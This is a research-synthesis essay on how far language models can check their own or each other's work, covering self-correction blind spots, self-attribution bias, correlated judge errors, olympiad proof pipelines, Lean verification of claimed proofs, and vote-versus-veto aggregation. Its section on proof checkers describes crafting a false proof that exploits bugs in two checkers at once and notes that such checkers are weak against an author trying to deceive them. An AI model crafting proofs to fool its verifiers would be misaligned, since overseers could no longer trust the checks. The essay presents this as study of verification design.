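Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the ability to correct an error from the tendency to do so. In one condition, Tsui placed a wrong solution in the model's own response and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same solution in the user's message, and the model wrote a new response. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes models had made on maths problems. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open models without long reasoning reached the right final answer.

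| Dataset | Error in the model's own response | Same error in the user's message | Own response, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Real errors in harder problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

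For Claude Sonnet 4 on GSM8K, these accuracies were 65.5% and 97.4%, which gives a blind spot of 33%. The average blind spot across the 14 models and three datasets was 64.5%.

The 64.5% figure is a relative drop in accuracy, measured on errors that the experimenter had inserted. Han misreads it as the share of a model's own errors that survive its own checking. Tsui also tested errors that three small open models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

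A reviewer may do somewhat better than that, because Tsui counted only cases that ended with the right answer, and a reviewer can reject a faulty solution without being able to solve the problem.

The evidence no longer supports the general claim that models cannot correct themselves. In Tsui's main test, models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot in the other models. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because the usual collections of example answers almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also altered steps in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often recovered,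 even without special training for long reasoning.

### Newer tests of a fresh role

Models that reason can still benefit from reviewing their work in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for software issues and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Tests determined which patches worked. When the model saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of a user's message, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one with probability 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch as a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

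Most of the loss came from failing patches, which got higher ratings than they had in a new conversation. Ratings of working patches rose less. In the formula, staying in the same conversation mainly raises α. In a related test with insecure code, models were up to five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation implied that they had written it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason produced no consistent improvement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for proofs. A model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

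Two further results from Khullar and colleagues help explain the effect. Presenting a patch as the reviewer's own earlier output did not harm the ratings when another model had written it, so the format alone was not the cause. Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch, while showing the patch in a new conversation, typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

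Labels matter more in other settings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The same selections scored about 4.9 when labeled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten models favored selections labeled as their own. The label may have had more influence here because the quality of story ingredients is a matter of taste, whereas a patch either works or doesn't. Leaving the author unnamed takes no extra effort and avoids the problem in both cases.

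The evidence from ordinary review work is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and asked the same model to find them. The score below is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported errors that matched a planted one and the share of planted errors found.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, sees only the finished work | 28.6% |
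| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| A second review in the original session | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported that lead as significant, but later excluded one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The p-value would be 0.043 with that run included.

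Song's design may also understate the benefit of a fresh role. The errors were planted, so any bias toward the model's own work should have been weaker than in Khullar and colleagues' study, where models judged their own failing patches. Starting afresh does not guarantee a good review, since the new session found only 27% of the planted errors. Using another developer's model did not clearly help either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the same material, Song detected no significant difference in F1 between a new session of the same model and a review by GPT-5.4, though the two caught partly different errors.

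### How often the common wrong answer gets through

The candidates that decide the outcome are the mistakes the author makes most often, and if the same model reviews them, these may be exactly the ones it accepts. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and then each judged every wrong answer from all six, so every acceptance was a mistake.

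All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the other models' wrong answers, even after adjustment for how lenient each reviewer generally was and how convincing each model's errors were. Adjusting for leniency makes this comparison cleaner than most.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* supports the same conclusion across a broader range of tasks. It measures how much accuracy a system gains by drawing new candidates until the reviewer accepts one, which is the situation the odds formula describes. The gains were low when models reviewed their own solutions or those of related models, because they accepted wrong solutions.

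A model's review of its own work may still be useful despite these two results. A reviewer that accepts its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes may still accept them less often than correct answers, and then β/α is above 1. A ratio above 1 makes an accepted candidate more likely to be right, but to overturn the vote, the ratio for the common wrong answer has to exceed u/v, its lead over the right answer. That lead is 2 in the mowing example and 124 in the competition problem. A model's average false acceptance rate on its own work is a poor guide to whether the ratio for a particular mistake will exceed u/v, so the rate has to be measured on the mistakes that win votes.

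### A pipeline for olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put a reviewer at the centre of a complete system. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems that require full proofs, so there are no short final answers to vote on. One model plays every role, with different instructions for each. The pipeline has six steps:

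1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells the model to present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its reasoning allowance in the first step, and this step gives it a second one.
3. A verifier checks the solution line by line and writes a report of the problems it finds.
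4. An optional review of the report removes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in light of the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts the solution if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious problems keep coming back.

The system runs this procedure several times from scratch if necessary.

Under its prompt, the verifier must act as a verifier, "NOT a solver", and must not correct errors or fill gaps. It therefore judges whether the proof works as written, rather than whether it could make the proof work. A reader who silently repairs a faulty step may believe the step was sound.

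The prompt tells the verifier to distinguish two kinds of problem. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, as when a proof subtracts one inequality from another as if they were equations, or gets a sum wrong. The verifier must then skip whatever depends on that step but still check independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may well be true but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier notes the gap, assumes the conclusion is true, and checks the rest of the proof, because stopping at the gap could leave a later fatal error undetected.

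The pipeline solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. Their figure would correspond to 36 of the competition's 42 points, or full marks on five problems and one point on the sixth. They compare it with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. It had each model write 32 solutions and pick its own best one for human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1% this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

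The difference is large, but it cannot all be credited to the reviewer.

- The two systems did not have the same budget. The pipeline could go through many rounds of checking and rewriting, and could start again from scratch. In an earlier experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues, nine responses from a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. Comparisons that ignore the number of calls can therefore credit a method with gains that simple repetition would match or beat.
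- The pipeline revises its solutions. Some of the gain may come from the second reasoning allowance in step 2, before the verifier has read anything.
- There were only six problems. All three models failed on the same one, so the three results are not independent confirmations either.
- The baseline was selection by the model itself. It shows that models were poor at picking out their own best proof, and nothing about how a review compares with a majority vote.

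MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university-level contest, the International Mathematics Competition 2025. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. This result answers some of the doubts, because outsiders ran the test on new problems after the code was public. However, the extra computation and the revision still account for part of the difference.

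Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier was wrong, so neither competition gives values for β and α. Their impression from long use is that the verifier seldom misses a critical error, that another run usually catches any it does miss, and that it sometimes flags steps a mathematician would consider trivial.

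## How independent the reviewer must be

A reviewer adds little if it makes mistakes on the same cases as the author. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because one way to make software reliable was to have several people write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agreed on.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, working from the same specification without cooperating. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared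 with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates.

Some of the student programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Working apart stopped them from copying each other's errors, but many of them found the same parts of the task hard.

### Errors that do not coincide

Two checkers make independent errors if a mistake by one on a given case leaves the chance of a mistake by the other unchanged. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts a share α of wrong candidates, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. Both accept the same wrong candidate with probability

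α² + ρα(1 − α).

If each reviewer errs on 20% of cases (α = 0.2), both err on 4% of cases when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). When their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), both err on the same 20%, and the second reviewer is useless. Using a different name, prompt or vendor may lower ρ, but measuring by how much requires giving both reviewers the same cases and counting the mistakes they share.

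Overlap between the reviewer and the author can do more damage by increasing a common wrong answer's lead. Suppose a reviewer solves the mowing question again and accepts a candidate only if the answers match. If it has the same tendencies as the author, it accepts the wrong answer, 40 dollars, 60% of the time and 24 dollars 30% of the time. The wrong answer's lead then grows from 2 to 1 among all candidates to 4 to 1 among accepted ones (0.6 × 0.6 against 0.3 × 0.3).

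Now suppose the reviewer is a model that gives the right answer, 24 dollars, half of the time and the author's wrong answer, 40 dollars, a fifth of the time. The right answer then leads by 0.15 to 0.12. This reviewer is not especially good at math, but it seldom repeats the author's mistake. A reviewer can therefore overturn the vote without being fully independent.

### Degrees of separation

System designers can separate the reviewer from the author in several ways. The table lists them roughly from least to most separate.

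| Reviewer | What the separation removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Some careless slips, through a second look | The earlier reasoning and the pull of the earlier answer |
| Same model, new conversation | The influence of the earlier conversation | The model's gaps in knowledge and habitual misreadings |
| Same model, new instructions | Errors the author missed because it was not looking for them | Errors the model cannot recognise even when it looks |
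| Another model | Errors peculiar to the author's model | Errors common to many models, and ambiguity in the question |
| Another kind of evidence, such as a test run or a proof checker | Errors that the test or checker can expose | Errors in what the test or formal statement asks for |

When a model checks its answer to the mowing question in the same conversation, the line 10 × 4 = 40 is still in its context. A new conversation removes that line. In Khullar and colleagues' test with software patches, starting a new conversation was enough to improve the ratings, and the blind spot Tsui measured also depends on whose turn contains the error. But a model that overlooks the unpaid mowings nearly every time it reads the question will probably overlook them in a new conversation too.

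New instructions can direct the reviewer's attention to something the author missed. A reviewer that must list every condition in the question before it checks any arithmetic would have a better chance of noticing the four unpaid mowings. But instructions can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and they may only make it object more often.

A reviewer that runs on a different model does not repeat the errors that only the author's model makes. In the medical-image test in *Verification Mirage*, all six models were more lenient towards their own wrong answers, which suggests that using a different model has some benefit. Switching vendors is less certain to help, because models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and two products with different names may run on the same underlying model.

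A program or a reference work provides a different kind of evidence. A program that adds up the girl's pay mowing by mowing will not make an arithmetic slip, but it will still print 40 dollars if the model that wrote it entered 4 dollars for all ten mowings. Tests of code have the same weakness when one model writes both the code and the tests, since it can misread the task the same way in both.

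### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel gains from using different models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

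The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with the same correction that Bay and Yearick applied to repeated attempts at one question. Nine judges then count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. With the same correlation, two reviewers that each missed 20% of wrong candidates would both miss about 10% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

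All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, multiplying their individual error rates would give an expected 0.04 such pairs. They were all right on 290 pairs, about ten times the 29 expected under independence. Among the 319 pairs on which all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some pairs are harder than others, so models could make the same errors even without a common flaw. Kohli tried to account for this by simulating independent judges on pairs of similar difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72.0%, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. Grouping the pairs more finely by difficulty raised this to 13.5%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a pair can be easy for people and hard for language models, so difficulty may explain more of the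 gap than these figures suggest.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI. SNLI has the same three labels, while the task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Vote of nine judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.48 |

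The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and someone without labelled data would not have known which to trust.

Changing the prompt or the temperature, or letting the models reason step by step, made little difference, and the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5. It was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Cleverer ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The best of the established methods closed 11% of the gap to an independent panel, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct labels.

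Some of the apparent shared error in these tests may be a shared difference in interpretation. When all nine judges were wrong on MNLI, they had wrongly answered "contradiction" about half of the time, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. The models may use a looser standard for contradiction than most people do. There is less room for such differences in judging whether a step in a proof is valid, so the figure of two effective votes does not necessarily hold for other kinds of review.

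### A panel that solves the problem again

Liu (2026) reports a more favourable result in *LLMs as a Jury*. Liu drew 12 candidates per question from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. In one, the same model scored its own candidates. In another, four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the question once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer decided the choice. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was right.

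| Benchmark | Vote over 12 samples | Model scores its own candidates | Panel of four models | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six questions, because the benchmark has only 30. The gain on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance. The gain on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, was clearly real. Liu found the same pattern when a DeepSeek model replaced Qwen3-235B as the author.

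Some of the gain could come from panel members that are better at the task than the model that wrote the answer. Liu also compared panels matched for size and accuracy, and still attributes the gain to errors that differ between models. Four models with less correlated errors, answering once each, also beat a vote over 32 samples from a single model.

The model that scored its own candidates did poorly, which fits the worry about shared errors. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro successfully reviewed its own solutions. That review was unusually thorough, with 50 verdicts on each solution.

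Liu's panel members never read a candidate, so they can't point to a faulty step and are not reviewers in the sense used here. But not reading it makes them more independent of the author, since a persuasive but wrong argument can't mislead them.

### Failing together and giving the same answer

Liu also provides a formula that helps to reconcile the two studies. Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question right, which varies between questions, and let s be the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most attractive wrong answer. If all M models on a panel have the same p on each question, the probability that they all agree on that wrong answer is

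sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where E is the average over questions. The second factor is the chance that all the models fail together. The first is the chance that, having failed, they all give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the product the shared-error floor, because agreement among the models gives no warning of these errors.

Suppose four models are right 70% of the time on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Under the distribution of difficulty Liu assumes, all four are wrong on 6.6% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.3, they all give the same wrong answer on only 0.05% of questions, because their wrong answers usually differ. If s is 0.9, they do so on 4.3%.

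On a maths problem whose answer can be any whole number, models have many ways to be wrong, so the right answer can win a vote even when several models fail. Liu never saw all four models agree on a wrong answer in two years of AIME problems, but they did so on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Liu's summary describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, a maths benchmark, and 3.0% on GPQA Diamond, a science one.

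A reviewer that only accepts or rejects can be wrong about a given candidate in only one way, so s is 1. For example, if two such reviewers are both wrong about a flawed proof, they both accept it. Kohli's judges had almost as few ways to be wrong, with one or two wrong labels available. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and they all chose the same wrong label on 29 of them.

The two studies also use different baselines. Kohli compares a panel to nine independent judges and to the best judge on the panel, while Liu compares a panel to repeated samples from one model. Getting only two effective votes from nine calls is inefficient, but it can still be better than resampling a model that keeps making the same mistake.

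Legal questions have a small set of possible answers and depend on memory. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so an equal vote would give the weakest model as much influence as the best. If two models were both wrong and chose at random among the three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. They would agree more often if one wrong option was especially tempting.

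When the models had to write out answers to other questions in the benchmark, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. Another model answering from memory is a weak check on these citations because it may have the same gaps in its knowledge. Looking up the cited law or ruling shows whether it exists and what it contains, and is a more independent check than using another vendor's model.

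### Reviewers that do different work

Two reviewers can also be less alike if they examine a candidate solution in different ways. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, compared ordinary judges, which read a whole solution and give a verdict, with a system that breaks the solution into small changes.

The system, also called Theoria, rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model calls then check whether the justification covers everything that changed.

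On the mowing question, a solution that multiplies 10 by 4 assumes that the neighbour pays for all ten mowings. Theoria's format requires the solution to add this assumption to the list, whereas ordinary prose could leave it unstated. The reviewer then has to look for it in the problem, which does not state it.

Saldivar and Slivinski distinguish two ways to miss an error. The format may fail to expose it, or the reviewer may overlook it after the format has exposed it. This gives

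P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overlooked | exposed).

Their format should lower the first term for hidden assumptions and invented citations. It should make little difference for arithmetic errors, which are visible in any format, or for real theorems applied where they do not hold.

Theoria's judges caught 94.7% of the errors planted in 95 proofs, and the whole-solution judges caught 83.2%. For hidden assumptions the rates were 90.6% and 62.5%, and for invented citations 100% and 90%. The two kinds of judge had identical rates on the other two kinds of error. Judging by these percentages, Theoria caught 11 more errors in total, nine of which were hidden assumptions. Because the errors were planted, the test doesn't show how either kind of judge would treat its own model's mistakes.

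The more direct evidence on independence comes from a test on 185 expert-level questions. Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right, and whole-solution judges were about as accurate when they approved a similar number. But the two approaches often went wrong on different problems. Saldivar and Slivinski measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of errors both made divided by the number at least one made, and found values from 0.14 to 0.36.

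At 91.4%, Theoria wrongly approved nine answers. If a whole-solution judge also wrongly approved nine, they shared roughly two to five of these errors. If each had made nine errors at random across all 185 questions, the index would be about 0.03. But wrong approvals can occur only where the proposed answer was wrong, so the index expected by chance is higher. The errors were mostly different, but they do not seem to have been fully independent.

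This is compatible with Kohli's finding, since Kohli changed the model and kept the task almost the same, while Saldivar and Slivinski changed the reviewer's task. Their judges are still language models, and a misreading of the problem may survive both kinds of review. If the first state records "at least" where the problem has "at most", every later step can still be valid. Theoria checks the first state against the problem text, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that this check can miss subtle misreadings.

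### What checked the Exponential Time Hypothesis proofs

A computer-checked proof provides much stronger evidence than a panel of language models, but part of it may still depend on a model reviewing its own work. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows where computer checking stops and the model's own review begins.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three switches. Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation at the same time. Both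 companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

Lean's central checking program, the kernel, verified that each formal proof establishes the theorem stated in its file. This check is independent of the author in the way that matters most, because the kernel doesn't share Claude's habits of reasoning and a confident argument can't influence it. It applies fixed rules and rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow.

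The kernel did not compare that theorem with the one in the paper. Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), states that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, that AI models also wrote the Lean proof, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. The notes published with the code state that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says."

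In terms of the table above, the logic was checked by another kind of evidence, but as far as these statements show, the comparison with the paper was checked at best by a new conversation with the same model. That check could miss a translation error if the model tended to misunderstand the same definition each time. Suppose the formal definition of an algorithm allowed a different program for every n, with no limit on its length. Each program could then contain a table of all the answers. The formal theorem would be true and easy to prove, but it would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

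Szeider has since read OpenAI's formal statement and reports, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time. OpenAI's paper gives the exponent as O(n log log n/√log n), and the Lean proof has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello also read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

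In both proofs, too, the company's Lean code counted steps on a theoretical machine, while its paper gave the running time on a model of an ordinary computer. Neither choice is a mistake, but two separate projects left the connection between the machines out of the formal proof, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers ran into trouble in the same places. In November, Carlos Toledo, who works independently of both companies, reported checks that connect the two machines. Novaknown notes that Claude agents wrote the connection and that some of it is still in prose.

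### Several proof checkers

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers therefore recommend running important proofs through several separately written checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Knight and Leveson tested this approach. For years, people found very few bugs that would have let a false proof through.

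In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs that let a proof checker accept a false proof. A notice from Lean describes one in Lean's kernel that nanoda, an outside checker, did not have. Nanoda had a different bug, and a researcher built a single false proof that exploited both. Because the bugs were unrelated, an ordinary proof would hardly ever have triggered both, but someone who designs a proof to pass can look for that combination. Using checkers that rarely fail together on ordinary proofs is therefore weaker protection against an author that is trying to deceive them. Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to.

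Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Using more checkers makes it less likely that all of them share a weakness, while a proof about one checker can rule out a whole class of weaknesses. Lean's public comparison now includes 36 checkers, so users can combine a formally verified checker with several others.

### When the formal statement means something else

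Even a perfect checker doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example that states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

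Someone would notice this error as soon as they tried to prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous, because the proof still works. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena estimates that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

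Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To understand what the formal theorem means, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is plausible, since most mistakes in such an intricate statement would make it false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the statement easier to prove.

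Even when a theorem has been proved in Lean, the written proof may still contain a mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. This matters to anyone who plans to reuse a step from the written proof, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

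The Riemann hypothesis had a better starting point because the formal statement to be proved was written independently of the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, with about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community confirmed within a day that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib's contributors check its contents carefully, and any misunderstanding Claude had of the hypothesis could not have changed the library's statement of it.

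## Giving the reviewer a vote or a veto

The system can count a reviewer's verdict as a vote alongside the samples, use it to weight each candidate answer, or use it to veto candidates. This choice limits which mistakes the reviewer can correct, however good its judgement is.

Suppose seven samples of the mowing question split five to two in favour of 40 dollars, and the reviewer's ballot for 24 dollars replaces one of the seven. Even if it replaces a ballot for 40 dollars, that wrong answer still wins four to three. The replacement could change the result only if the split were already four to three. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, proves this for any odd number of ballots k. If s of them favour one of two options, the margin is |2s − k|. Replacing one ballot changes s by at most one, so the outcome can change only when the margin is one. Adding the verdict as an eighth ballot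 can at most turn a four-to-three split into a tie.

A reviewer with a single vote can't overturn a large wrong majority, even if the reviewer is never wrong, but a reviewer with a veto can. Suppose five candidate answers are 40 dollars and one is 24 dollars, which is correct. The right answer wins if the reviewer rejects the first five and accepts the 24. However, a veto also allows a mistaken reviewer to reject five correct candidates.

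### What one ballot does to a close vote

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured whether replacing one ballot helps in votes where that ballot can change the outcome. One model answered each question seven times, and a call to a second model replaced one of the seven. Each ballot recorded only whether its call was right. Recording this requires the answer key, so the experiment is a diagnostic and not a deployable method.

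With seven ballots, a close vote is either wrong with three right ballots or right with four. Let q₃ and q₄ be the shares of close votes of each kind, and a₃ and a₄ the second model's accuracy on them. Averaged over which ballot it replaces, the change in accuracy on close votes is

(4/7) × [q₃a₃ − q₄(1 − a₄)].

The first product counts wrong votes that the second model can fix, and the second product counts right votes that it can break. The factor 4/7 appears because replacing a ballot changes the result only if that ballot was one of the four in the majority. The bracket also equals the second model's accuracy on close votes minus the vote's accuracy on them.

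Each pair of percentages below lists the author's figure first and the second model's figure second. The author's overall figure is for its single samples, and its figure on close votes is for its majority vote.

| Author, second model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on close votes | Close votes | Change on close votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1%, 86.1% | 44.1%, 86.4% | 59 of 570 | +24.2 points |
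| Maths: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini | 84.1%, 63.2% | 74.5%, 54.9% | 51 of 380 | −11.2 points |
| Code: Kimi-K2.7-Code, GPT-4.1 mini | 87.9%, 87.1% | 78.6%, 35.7% | 14 of 248 | −24.5 points |
| Code: Doubao 1.5 Lite, GPT-5.4 | 68.3%, 98.8% | 66.7%, 97.2% | 36 of 240 | +17.5 points |

These are large changes to a small share of the votes. The gain of 24.2 points in the first row raises accuracy over all 570 votes by only 2.5 points.

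The third row shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the author's samples overall, but it was right on only 5 of the 14 close votes. Most of its overall score came from questions where one vote could not change the result. The 14 votes come from just nine programming tasks, and Shu treats this result as exploratory, but another test supports the same point. Shu took a strong second model and randomly turned its right verdicts into wrong ones until its overall accuracy matched the author's. It still gained 11.5 points on close votes, because its errors were now largely unrelated to which questions were contested.

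An extra sample from the author makes a poor tie-breaker for the same reason. Close votes occur on questions the author gets right about half the time. Another call to GPT-4o mini was right 65.4% of the time overall but only 44.1% of the time on close votes, the same as the original vote, so using it as a tie-breaker did not change accuracy.

The evidence that a weak reviewer does real damage applies more to accept-or-reject ballots than to votes on answers. Ordinary voting counts answers rather than right and wrong ballots. A second model that makes a mistake usually gives a new wrong answer, which adds no votes to the wrong answer already in the lead. When Shu recounted the maths experiments this way, using the second model's own answers, the loss of 11.2 points shrank to 0.9, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gained 15.0 points on the votes it could change. Shu had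 not saved the programs from the code experiments, so nobody can recount those.

In a more practical case, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* had seven models judge 3,241 programs and used a run of 20% of each program's tests as an extra vote. The panel made 569 errors, but only 199 were on close votes, so one extra vote could not have fixed the other 370. Letting the tests decide every close vote raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, and the tests had to run on only 16.2% of the programs. The tests alone reached 87.6%, and the best single judge reached 87.2%. This comparison favors the tests, because they were a subset of the tests that defined a correct program. Even so, giving a reviewer only one vote wastes most of its benefit when it is better than the panel. Running the tests also took about a hundredth as long as calling a judge.

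### Weighting each candidate

A weighted vote lets the reviewer influence every candidate. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights under some simplifying assumptions. Each candidate adds to the total for its answer a weight of

log [P(verdict | right) / P(verdict | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1)/(1 − q)],

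where q is the author's chance of being right and m is the number of different answers in the pool.

The reviewer in the earlier mowing calculation accepts 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. With q = 0.3 and three answers, an accepted candidate gets a weight of 0.83 and a rejected one gets −1.41. The average totals for the ten samples are −4.4 for 40 dollars, 1.1 for 24 dollars and −0.7 for 28 dollars. Counting only accepted candidates gave the right answer, 24 dollars, a slim lead of 2.4 to 1.8. The lead is much wider with these weights because each rejection counts against an answer instead of only removing a vote for it.

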